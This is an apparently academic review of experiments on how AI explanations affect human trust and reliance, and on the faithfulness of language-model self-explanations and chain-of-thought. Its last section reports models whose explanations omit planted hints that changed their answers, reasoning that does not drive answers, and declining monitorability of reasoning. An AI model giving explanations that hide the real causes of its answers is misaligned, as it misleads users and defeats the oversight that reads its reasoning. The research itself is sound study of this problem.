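Average performance does not show whether people accept more right advice, more wrong advice or both. Bansal and colleagues examined this with tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, as in the persuasive column of the example.

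An experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggests that unfaithful explanations cannot fully account for such results. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its output. The weights are an intrinsic explanation, so they were perfectly faithful to the model. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its outputs, which indicates that they understood it, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

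Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, directly measured whether people changed their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion. In their study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then chose again. Some also saw which features had influenced the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text. Across all groups, 65.5% of first choices and 72.3% of final choices were correct, so people with the AI did about as well as the AI alone.

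When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. That is some discrimination, but it also means that they kept about half of the mistakes the AI could have corrected. The written explanations affected people differently depending on their experience:

| Participants who saw written explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
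|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without experience found the text almost equally convincing in both cases. Spillner and colleagues report that a written explanation made people 6.5 times as likely to switch as no explanation, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. If 36% of people switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 means that about 79% switch with one, slightly more than double.

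Some of the difference between formats may also come from the suggestions rather than the explanations. The researchers scripted the suggestions in the first round, but used a trained model in the later round, where participants saw texts or bar charts. The analysis was exploratory because Spillner and colleagues changed their plans after discovering how little attention people paid. They had hidden an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who received that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

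Hunsicker and colleagues designed explanations that should have exposed the AI's mistakes. Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. The algorithm gave three applicants accurate suitability scores and the other three scores that were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how grades, experience and other features had affected each score. For the wrong scores, the researchers also shifted the bars downwards, so anyone who compared the chart with the CV could see that something was wrong. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a serious weakness when the CV listed an above-average grade.

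Participants who saw the explanatory charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than participants who did not, but followed the accurate scores about as closely. The two groups reported nearly the same trust, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference. The group with charts reported a better understanding of the algorithm, 3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale, although the charts had not helped them find its errors. Hunsicker and colleagues had mentioned beforehand that explanations might merely convince people, but they tested the effect on wrong scores only in an exploratory analysis. Their main prediction, that explanations would make errors more surprising, failed.

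People were not helpless without explanations. On average, final ratings differed from accurate scores by 14.7 points and from wrong scores by 26.9. To find out why, Hunsicker and colleagues asked how far each score had violated participants' expectations. They then divided the effect of accuracy into a part associated with surprise and a remainder:

| Outcome | Total effect of accurate scores | Part associated with less surprise | Remainder |
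|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (five-point scale) | +0.44 | +0.45 | −0.01 |
| Distance from the algorithm's score (points) | −12.3 | −5.3 | −7.0 |

Surprise accounts for the whole difference in reported trust but less than half of the difference in behaviour, which is further evidence that trust and reliance have partly different causes. The result is weaker evidence that surprise reduces trust, because participants rated both at the same time and may have disliked a score first and then called it unexpected. Hunsicker and colleagues also made surprise central to their analysis only after registering a different plan.

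### Telling users about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether advance warnings help people trust a system to the right degree. For each of 15 photographs of skin lesions, all participants saw the same melanoma score, reliability score and heat map made with Integrated Gradients, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of adding an explanation. The groups differed in how they were introduced to the system. One group saw no example predictions, three saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and the last also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

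According to the abstract, disclosing these limits reliably affected how well case-by-case judgements matched the system's performance, but the detailed results are less convincing. Ventura and colleagues compared the judgements with six measures of performance. The group that learned about the limits differed significantly from the group without examples on three of these measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers call the differences "inconsistent" in their discussion, and they found no effect on the general trust questionnaire after accounting for prior attitudes.

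The set of photographs a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the system matters more than information about it. But part of the 31% comes from how calibration is calculated. If two people both report 70% trust, and the AI is right on 70% of one person's cases and 50% of the other's, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is off by 20 points, even though neither reacted to what they saw. The photographs explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, as would be expected, because they were not told the true diagnoses.

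### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an account of why explanations help in some experiments and not in others. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of catching a mistake. In its simplest form, and assuming that a check always reveals an error, a person should check when

p × L > c

where p is how likely she thinks it is that the answer is wrong, L is what a mistake would cost her, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose the loan officer thinks that 20% of recommendations are wrong and that each mistake will cost her 30 minutes of extra work. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes to her:

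| Situation | Value of checking | Cost of checking | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, so she must review the whole file | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | Accepts without checking |
| A long explanation that is hard to verify | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Accepts without checking |
| An explanation she can verify quickly | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Checks |
| The same explanation, but so convincing that she now expects only 5% of answers to be wrong | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | Accepts without checking |

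Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments, mostly with mazes for which a simulated AI suggested the exit. Tracing a route through a large maze takes effort, but if the explanation draws the route, a person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. Explanations reduced this overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided.

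The account would also explain why most of Spillner and colleagues' participants missed the hidden instruction. It appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little to gain by reading on. Across the experiment, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

The ease of checking an AI's output may also explain one of the largest benefits in this literature. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes experiments in which experts performed real tasks from their own field with an AI's help. In a manufacturing task, those who also saw heat maps had a median error rate about one-fifth that of experts who saw only the AI's output. A heat map directs experts to a particular part of a picture, where they can judge what is there. A bar chart of feature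 scores doesn't help a loan officer in this way, because she cannot tell from looking at an applicant's debts whether the applicant will default.

The job applicants' charts are harder to reconcile with the account. Comparing a bar with a line in a CV takes seconds, yet the charts made people follow the wrong scores more closely. Participants may have had too little at stake, or the charts may have lowered their estimate of p, as in the last row of the table. Making an explanation easy to check is therefore not enough if it also persuades people that they have no reason to check.

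Designers can also make AI advice harder to accept without thinking, rather than easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that do this, including one that made people choose for themselves before they saw the AI's choice. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Choosing an interface by user satisfaction would therefore have ruled out the most effective design. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, and they warn that this could make people ignore good advice as well as bad.

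An explanation can make an answer easier to check without being faithful to the model. For example, if an AI explains its solution to a maze by drawing a route, a person can check the route against the walls, even if the AI found the exit by some other method. A loan officer can seldom test a lending recommendation this way. She can check whether the applicant made the late payments that an explanation names, but this does not show that the model recommended refusal because of them.

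## Experiments that vary the fidelity of explanations

A loan officer who cannot check whether an explanation is faithful to the model might still trust faithful explanations more if unfaithful ones tend to look wrong, or less if the faithful ones are complicated or unwelcome. To test this, researchers need to explain the same outputs faithfully to some people and unfaithfully to others. Few have done this, and most of those who did changed something else at the same time.

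### Why fidelity might lower trust, or raise it

Any explanation short enough for a refusal letter has to leave things out, because nobody could read the complete description of a neural network that Gilpin and colleagues mention. But a short explanation can still be true. If the postcode raised the estimate, a bank can say so in as few words as it would need to say falsely that the debts did. This weakens the argument for a trade-off between fidelity and trust, which is that if people trust what they understand, a bank could gain trust by leaving out more.

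A better argument is that the truth may be unwelcome however well the bank words it. If an applicant's postcode was decisive in a rejection, the bank will probably earn more trust by blaming the applicant's debts than by giving the real reason. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which participants trusted the wolf classifier less after learning that it relied on snow, a fact that a company seeking their trust would have preferred to hide.

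However, false explanations can contradict what people see. If the applicant pays off her debts, as the letter seems to advise, and the bank refuses her again, she has good evidence that the letter was wrong. An officer who reads hundreds of files will notice that the bank lends to deeply indebted people from one district but refuses equally indebted people from another. A true explanation would avoid these contradictions, so it could earn more trust over time.

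Fidelity might also make no difference to user trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. People agreed to a request more often when it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one. The content of the reason mattered only when agreeing had more serious consequences. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but no content.

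### True and random highlights

Papenmeier and colleagues tested fidelity more directly than anyone else in this literature. They asked 327 people, of whom 286 gave valid answers, to imagine running a company's social media pages and to find offensive tweets. Participants first labelled 15 tweets without help. They were then told they would see 15 "very similar" tweets, but they labelled the same ones again, this time with a classifier's labels shown. Afterwards, they completed a questionnaire with 19 items on trust.

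Each participant used one of three classifiers. The first was a neural network that was right on 97% of test tweets. The second was a weighted sum of words, which was right on 76% after the researchers crudely set every weight to 1 or −1. The third was the same kind of network as the first, but trained on reversed labels, so it was right on only 3%. Some participants saw faithful highlights, which marked the four words that most affected the output. Others saw random highlights, which marked any four words, or no highlights. Combining the three classifiers with the three highlight conditions made nine groups of about 32 people each.

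To check the fidelity of the highlights, the researchers used a version of the sufficiency test, deleting all the words that weren't highlighted and running the classifier again. The label stayed the same for 97% to 100% of the test tweets with faithful highlights and for 72% to 77% with random highlights. The random highlights were therefore less faithful, but they still carried some information about the classifier, since half of the tweets were offensive and guessing would have matched only about half of the labels.

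The table shows participants' average reported trust and the share of opportunities in which they changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

| Classifier's accuracy | Measure | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Reported trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 97% | Changes to a wrong label | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Reported trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
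| 76% | Changes to a wrong label | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Reported trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | Changes to a wrong label | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Accuracy affected reported trust much more than fidelity did. Without highlights, trust was a full point higher for the best classifier than for the worst, while the largest difference between faithful and random highlights was 0.4. That difference, at 76% accuracy, was still significant and close to one standard deviation. It goes against a trade-off between fidelity and trust, because trust was lower with the random highlights. At the other two accuracy levels, fidelity made hardly any difference. Trust was never higher with faithful highlights than with none, and at 97% accuracy both kinds of highlight lowered it.

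Random highlights harmed trust more than faithful ones only for the 76% classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that three or four mistakes in 15 tweets made people pay attention, and that faithful highlights then gave them some idea of why the classifier had gone wrong, whereas random ones added nonsense to the mistakes. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the group that lost trust had also seen the least faithful highlights. In the fidelity check on the tweets that participants saw, random highlights preserved 64% of the labels for the 76% classifier and 74% for the other two.

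The behaviour at 97% accuracy is harder to interpret. People without highlights reported the most trust but followed the classifier's mistakes least, at a rate of 0.06, compared with 0.36 for people with faithful highlights. If this result is sound, it casts doubt on the expectation that faithful explanations prevent overreliance. However, the classifier was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to follow a mistake. With 32 people in a group, the two rates correspond to about two people and a dozen people. The researchers call their behavioural results ambiguous and ask for the measure to be validated.

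Participants also rated the worst classifier as less predictable than the best, at about 2 points against 3, although the two were equally predictable because one always gave the opposite label to the other. Reversing every label from the worst classifier would have given the right answer 97% of the time. Participants evidently judged the classifiers by whether the labels matched their own, so an explanation had little chance of changing their minds. Papenmeier and colleagues concluded that fidelity and trust interact in a more complex way than the literature had assumed. A follow-up article, *It's complicated*, appeared in 2022.

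### Random highlights are also implausible

If a classifier labels an insulting tweet as offensive and highlights "the", "on", "my" and "Tuesday", people can find this odd without knowing anything about the classifier. Faithful highlights would fall on the insult more often. Random highlights are therefore implausible as well as unfaithful, and the experiment cannot show which of the two lowered trust.

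Writing T for average trust makes the problem clearer:

T(faithful, plausible) − T(unfaithful, implausible)
= [T(faithful, plausible) − T(unfaithful, plausible)] + [T(unfaithful, plausible) − T(unfaithful, implausible)]

The first bracket is the effect of fidelity when both explanations are plausible, and the second is the effect of plausibility when both are unfaithful. If the faithful highlights were plausible, the two effects add up to 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4 for the 76% classifier. If plausibility accounts for the whole 0.4, fidelity has no effect of its own. If plausibility accounts for 0.6, the effect of fidelity is −0.2, and there would be a trade-off between fidelity and trust even though the combined result seems to refute one. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether people would also accept explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful.

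*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) comes close to isolating the effect of an explanation's plausibility on trust. In the experiment, 60 students saw 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. There was no classifier; the researchers chose the labels, making either 95% or 70% of them correct, and hand-drew the highlights that served as explanations. Some participants saw highlights on features such as eyes, ears and snouts, others saw them on the background or on vague patches of fur, and the rest saw none. Neither kind of highlight could be faithful because there was no model to represent, so the two kinds differed only in plausibility.

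The participants then looked at 50 new pictures and predicted whether the system would get each one right. Those who had seen background highlights expected significantly fewer correct answers than the other two groups, although all three groups had seen the system do equally well. When participants estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage, only the background-highlight and no-highlight groups differed significantly. Participants who had seen sensible highlights did not think more highly of the system than those who had seen none.

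This supports the reading that random highlights reduced trust because they looked absurd. Users would also lose trust in a model that recognised dogs by the grass behind them if its reasoning were explained truthfully, and Nourani and colleagues stress that meaningless highlights may be accurate. This suggests a trade-off between fidelity and trust, at least for models whose reasons look strange.

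Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured perceived accuracy, not trust. Participants also made no decisions of their own, and Spillner and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which results from such proxy tasks did not predict results on real decision tasks. Nourani and colleagues infer that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its past results do. Their analysis does not support this inference, because they compared the groups on the gap between estimated and observed accuracy, which already subtracts the past results.

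### Convincing reasons for a coin toss

If unfaithful explanations fail to raise trust only when they look absurd, convincing ones should raise it. Sadeghi and colleagues tested this with a program called SAL3, which chose its answers at random, so there were no reasons behind them. They told 162 people that SAL3 would help them predict strokes, rain or the safety of drinking water, and selected cases so that half of its answers were right. Participants made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw SAL3's answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own.

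The control group saw only SAL3's answers, while the other group also saw explanations. An algorithm generated these by searching the data for similar cases. For example, one explanation was that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. If fewer than 60% of the similar cases supported SAL3's answer, the algorithm instead listed features whose values would have to differ for the answer to change. It could always generate an explanation that supported a random answer.

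| Outcome | Odds ratio, explanations against none | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to match SAL3's | 2.18 | 1.04 to 4.56 |
| Higher confidence in the final answer | 2.06 | 1.04 to 4.07 |
| Stronger agreement with "I trust the system" | 2.68 | 1.36 to 5.31 |
| Stronger agreement that SAL3 could do the rest alone | 1.98 | 1.05 to 3.72 |

If 40% of people without explanations agreed that they trusted the system, an odds ratio of 2.68 would raise this to 64%. The effects on behaviour are less certain, because three of the four intervals nearly reach 1, which would mean no effect. Participants' confidence in their own answers affected switching more than explanations did. Those with no confidence in their first answer switched an estimated 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. For confident participants, the estimates were about 10% and 14%.

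The experiment shows that people can come to trust a worthless system because of explanations that have nothing to do with how it works. It doesn't show that false explanations increase trust more than true ones, because no participant saw a true one. The true explanation would have been that SAL3 picked the answer at random, which is very unlikely to have raised anyone's trust. For a system this bad, a trade-off between fidelity and trust almost certainly exists, though the experiment did not measure it.

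The participants were also less gullible than the results make them look. The explanations were false about SAL3, but their percentages came from real data and were partly informative about strokes. A person who knows little about strokes has some reason to change her mind on learning that 86% of similar people are at low risk. The explanations were still misleading, because they appeared only when they supported the answer and left out how many similar cases there were.

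Sadeghi and colleagues propose that experiments disagree because some answers are harder to judge than others. When people can easily see whether an answer is right, as with whether a tweet is offensive, they trust a system according to its performance and largely ignore its explanations. When they can't, as with whether it will rain tomorrow, they look for other signs of quality, such as a good explanation. This fits the strong effect of accuracy on trust in the tweet experiment. But the explanations also differed in plausibility, since the tweet experiment used random words and the rain experiment used arguments designed to persuade. Without tests of random explanations on a hard task, or persuasive false ones on an easy task, it is difficult to say which difference matters. Sadeghi and colleagues do cite a study by Chu and colleagues, which they count among the easy tasks, where faulty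 explanations did not significantly reduce trust.

Placebic explanations are a milder case because they are empty rather than false. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) report in *Should We Trust (X)AI?* that Eiband and colleagues found little difference in trust between real and placebic explanations. This agrees with Langer's result about requests and suggests that people sometimes respond to the presence of a reason without weighing it. But the experiment had 30 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

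### Whether people notice low fidelity unaided

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. The experiments mostly support this, although people do notice explanations that make no sense. In the tweet experiment, random highlights for the 76% classifier cut participants' rating of their own understanding from 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. But people who notice nonsense are judging plausibility, and they would also reject a faithful explanation that looked strange.

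Errors in charts of feature scores are harder to notice, because a wrong chart looks like a right one. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to predict school students' grades using LIME and SHAP charts. The researchers edited the charts by hand so that high-fidelity charts matched a ranking of the features by their importance to the model, and low-fidelity charts differed greatly from it. Participants reported about the same trust with high-fidelity charts, low-fidelity charts and no charts.

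The same experiment measured "behaviour-based trust" by how often people made appropriate decisions, although a person can decide well while distrusting the system. Both kinds of chart improved decisions about equally compared with no chart. Participants were supposed to use the true importance ranking along with the chart, so they may have had the right information whichever chart they saw. This is a more likely reason for the similar results than fidelity being irrelevant to performance.

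A deeper problem is that Wang and colleagues used a global ranking of features, whereas each chart explained the prediction for one student. The ranking came from permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across all students and measures how much worse the model does. If absences matter greatly in general but a student has none, a faithful chart for her might rank something else first, and editing it to match the global ranking could make it less faithful. The statistical tests were also weak because they treated the same 30 people as three separate groups, and a comparison between two separate groups of 30 misses a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. The experiment doesn't support a trade-off, but it can't rule one out.

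People seem to notice false written explanations more readily when they can compare responses. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant. The language model GPT-3.5 suggested the headlines and, in most versions, justified them. For some justifications, the researchers instructed it to give a false account of its reasoning. When participants rated one response at a time, they trusted the false justifications as much as the others, with average ratings close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false justifications significantly lower, but still above a response in which the model claimed only to have thought carefully.

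People outside experiments usually see one explanation at a time, so the ratings are probably the better guide to practice. But the study varied whether there was an instruction to lie, rather than a measured level of fidelity. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary justifications reflected the model's reasoning, and acknowledge that this may be wrong. The instruction to lie also changed the content of the justifications. In one version, the false justification referred to randomly chosen earlier articles by the same writer, while the ordinary one referred to similar articles. Participants could have ranked the false justification lower because it was irrelevant, without suspecting that it was false.

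In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate explanations of 100 hate speech classifications. A GPT model wrote the explanations, and in one version it also received SHAP scores for the classifier's output. Participants' ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with the thesis's measure of it (all correlations were below 0.03). Their trust hardly depended on whether the classification was correct, and stayed at 96% to 98% of its usual level when the classifier was wrong.

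The result about wrong classifications is striking, even from eight people. The result about faithfulness means less than it seems to, because Aziz took the true reasons from a dataset in which people had marked the words that justified each label. Like the pointing game, the measure therefore captures plausibility at least as much as fidelity. The thesis shows that faithfulness ratings did not follow the words other people had marked, but it is unknown whether they followed the classifier's actual reasons. Adding the SHAP scores, which do depend on the classifier, raised the faithfulness ratings by only about 0.17 on a five-point scale.

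### Where the evidence is thin

Sorting the explanations by fidelity and plausibility shows which comparisons these experiments allow. Plausibility depends on the reader, and only some of the researchers measured it, so a few placements rest on judgement.

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Word highlights that Papenmeier and colleagues took from the classifier; high-fidelity charts of Wang and colleagues, with the doubt about single students | Ribeiro and colleagues' account of the wolf classifier that relied on snow |
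| Unfaithful | Reasons given for random answers by Sadeghi and colleagues; animal features highlighted by Nourani and colleagues; purposely false justifications of Sharma and colleagues; Eiband and colleagues' placebic explanations, which were empty | Random words highlighted by Papenmeier and colleagues; backgrounds highlighted by Nourani and colleagues |

These experiments barely tested faithful but implausible explanations, which matter most for a trade-off between fidelity and trust. The bank must choose between a faithful but implausible explanation (the postcode counted) and an unfaithful but plausible one (the debts). None of the experiments showed people both kinds of explanation for the same model. Suitable material exists, since Papenmeier and colleagues mention research by Feng and colleagues in which faithful explanations made no sense to people. The highlights for the 3% classifier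 may also be faithful but implausible, because a highlighted insult looks strange beside the label "not offensive". However, trust in that classifier was so low with every display that it had little room to fall.

The evidence comparing faithful and unfaithful explanations that are equally plausible is also weak. It comes from two studies. Wang and colleagues used edited charts whose plausibility nobody measured, and Eiband and colleagues had only 30 participants. Both studies found little or no difference, as one would expect if people respond to plausibility and cannot tell how faithful an explanation is.

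Sperrle and colleagues noticed this shortage in 2020. They reviewed 21 comparative studies published from 2015 to 2019, mostly at conferences on human-computer interaction. Of these, 17 involved explanations, but only two manipulated fidelity. The list omits the tweet experiment and the one with cats and dogs, both from 2019, so the count was slightly too low. Only three of the 17 studies measured trust in the explanation itself. An officer who spots a false explanation may stop believing the explanations but trust the model as much as before, and a questionnaire about the system as a whole would show no change.

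Newer work has added more experiments with false explanations than experiments that isolate fidelity. Among the later studies, Sadeghi and colleagues did not include a faithful explanation, Sharma and colleagues did not check whether theirs was faithful, and Aziz compared explanations with human reasons. Larger samples have not solved this problem. Ventura and colleagues recruited 418 people in 2026 but showed all of them the same heat maps.

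An experiment could isolate fidelity by keeping the explanation's wording the same and changing the model. Suppose a bank has one model that uses debts and another that uses postcodes, and explains refusals by either model with "her debts led to the refusal". The explanation is faithful only to the first model but equally plausible for both. When the models agree on an application, the loan officer sees the same decision and the same words, so the officer's trust cannot depend on which model produced the decision. Fidelity can affect that trust only through applications where the models disagree, such as when the postcode model refuses someone with hardly any debt and the explanation still blames debts.

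If the models agree on 90% of applications, an officer who sees 15 (the number of tweets in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment) can expect one or two on which they disagree, and she would still have to notice them. Over a year at the bank she might see hundreds of these disagreements, whereas participants spent about 30 minutes on the experiment with cats and dogs and no more than 25 on the one with students' grades.

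## Explaining large language models

If the bank replaced its scoring model with a large language model, the loan officer could ask it why it recommended a refusal. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When the officer asks for a reason, the model continues the conversation with text that reads like a reason. That text is easier to understand than a chart of feature scores, but it comes from a network whose computation nobody can follow.

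### Four kinds of explanation

The officer would get a self-explanation, the model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, but the same network produces both the recommendation and the self-explanation, even though it writes the recommendation first. Asking for a reason in the same request as the recommendation can also change the recommendation, which fitting a surrogate never does. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, labels self-explanations "prompt-time" and uses "post-hoc" for other methods. A self-explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that affected the answer, but the way the model produces it doesn't guarantee that.

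Models can also write out reasoning before they answer. Palikhe and colleagues classify this as prompt-time too. That label suits models that have to be asked to work step by step, but it suits reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 less well, since developers train these to write out steps whatever the prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases, but discusses the faithfulness of the written reasoning under truthfulness, next to invented facts, rather than as a class of explanation.

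Reasoning text can more plausibly be called intrinsic than a self-explanation can, because the model uses it to compute the answer. But like attention weights, it shows only one stage of a much larger computation. It is a faithful explanation if the answer depends on it, if it leaves out no important cause, and if its words carry the same meaning in the network's computation as they do for the reader. Many users never see the reasoning text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. A summary is a post-hoc account of the reasoning text.

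Researchers can also ignore the text and study the network's internals. In a common method called activation patching, they run the model on two applications that differ only in a late payment. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.9 with a clean record and 0.2 with a late payment. A researcher reruns the second application but replaces one internal value with its value from the first run. If the probability rises to 0.76, that value accounts for

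(0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 80%

of the difference. A method called ACDC automates a similar test for the connections between a model's components and deletes those that hardly affect the output. What remains is a circuit, a small part of the network that performs the task. Other methods look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to one recognisable idea, such as "overdue payment".

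Palikhe and colleagues classify circuit analysis as post-hoc, and their examples use versions of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. A circuit is faithful if running it alone reproduces the model's outputs and switching it off removes the behaviour. Patching one value at a time can miss components that substitute for each other, just as deleting one of 18 similar loans hardly changed the estimated risk in the earlier example. A feature's label also needs testing, because a feature called "overdue payment" may also respond to certain districts.

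The remaining option is to build the language model from parts that people can read. A concept bottleneck language model works like the image models described earlier, but its concept scores determine an answer or the next token. A sparse-weight model keeps most of its connections at exactly zero, so each component affects only a few others, which makes behaviour easier to trace. Developers choose both designs before training, so both would count as intrinsic. The overview by Palikhe and colleagues has no category for them, because it classifies explanations only as post-hoc or prompt-time.

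These designs do not guarantee fidelity either. The concept scores can carry information other than the concepts they are named for, as in the older image models, and a list of named concepts is unlikely to be enough for choosing every next word. If developers add unnamed scores to compensate, the named ones explain only part of each output. In a sparse-weight model the connections are visible, but finding out what each component responds to still takes the same kind of post-hoc analysis as in an ordinary network.

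### Planting a hint

Researchers test generated explanations mainly by changing something and watching the text and the answer. One test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, plants a cause and checks whether the text mentions it. In the loan example, an analyst would first ask the model for a recommendation. She would then add a note to the file that the branch manager expects a refusal, ask again, and keep only the cases in which the recommendation changed to a refusal. The last step is to count how often the text gives the note as a reason:

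acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint) / (answers that the hint changed)

If the model switches to a refusal and its explanation mentions only debts, that explanation omits a cause that the analyst knows to be real.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues found low rates of hint acknowledgement in 2025, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did.

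How often models acknowledge hints also depends on the type of hint. Young's models acknowledged hints that appealed to agreement with the user 53.9% of the time, and hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. It therefore makes little sense to give a model's faithfulness as a percentage without saying what type of hint the researchers used.

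It is hard to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young cites a comparison of three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, whose overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two papers may come from the classifiers alone. In a separate keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers, and infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Keywords are weak evidence for that, because a text can mention a professor's opinion only to dismiss it. Still, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

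*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem for every test that alters the input. A language model can give different answers to the same question, or change its answer because of a missing comma, so some answers may have switched to the hinted one for reasons other than the hint. Young used settings that minimise random variation between runs, but these do not remove sensitivity to small changes in wording.

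Researchers can also remove a cause instead of adding one. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with eight models that answer questions about pictures. An editing program removes one object, such as a backpack, and the test checks whether the explanation mentions the object when its removal affects the answer. A simple score counts a failure only if the answer changes and no explanation mentions the object. If only five answers in 100 change, this score is 95% even if the explanations never mention the object. A stricter score is the correlation between how far the answer probabilities shift and whether the explanation mentions the object.

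By the stricter score, explanations that the models wrote after answering were more faithful than reasoning they wrote beforehand. One might expect the opposite, because the earlier reasoning feeds into the answer. The models' trained reasoning modes were switched off where possible, so the result concerns reasoning that a prompt requested.

A hint test can reveal an omission, but a model that mentions every planted hint may still omit other causes of its answer. Results for one generation of models may also not hold for the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, meaning how well an observer can detect problems by reading it, had decreased.

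### Altering the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can omit a cause of its answer and still affect that answer. To test whether the reasoning has an effect, researchers edit it and let the model continue from the edited version. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that its effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) works step by step on 16 more recent models. It uses two measures, which correspond to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of feature explanations:

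necessity = (steps whose removal changes the answer) / (steps tested)

sufficiency = (steps that produce the answer by themselves) / (steps tested)

General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, had a necessity below 18%, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74% to 88% on five of six tasks and a sufficiency of at most 2%, but its necessity was only 24% on medical questions. The paper attributes the high values to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Longer reasoning alone was not enough, since Grok-4 scored lower on a sentiment task with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

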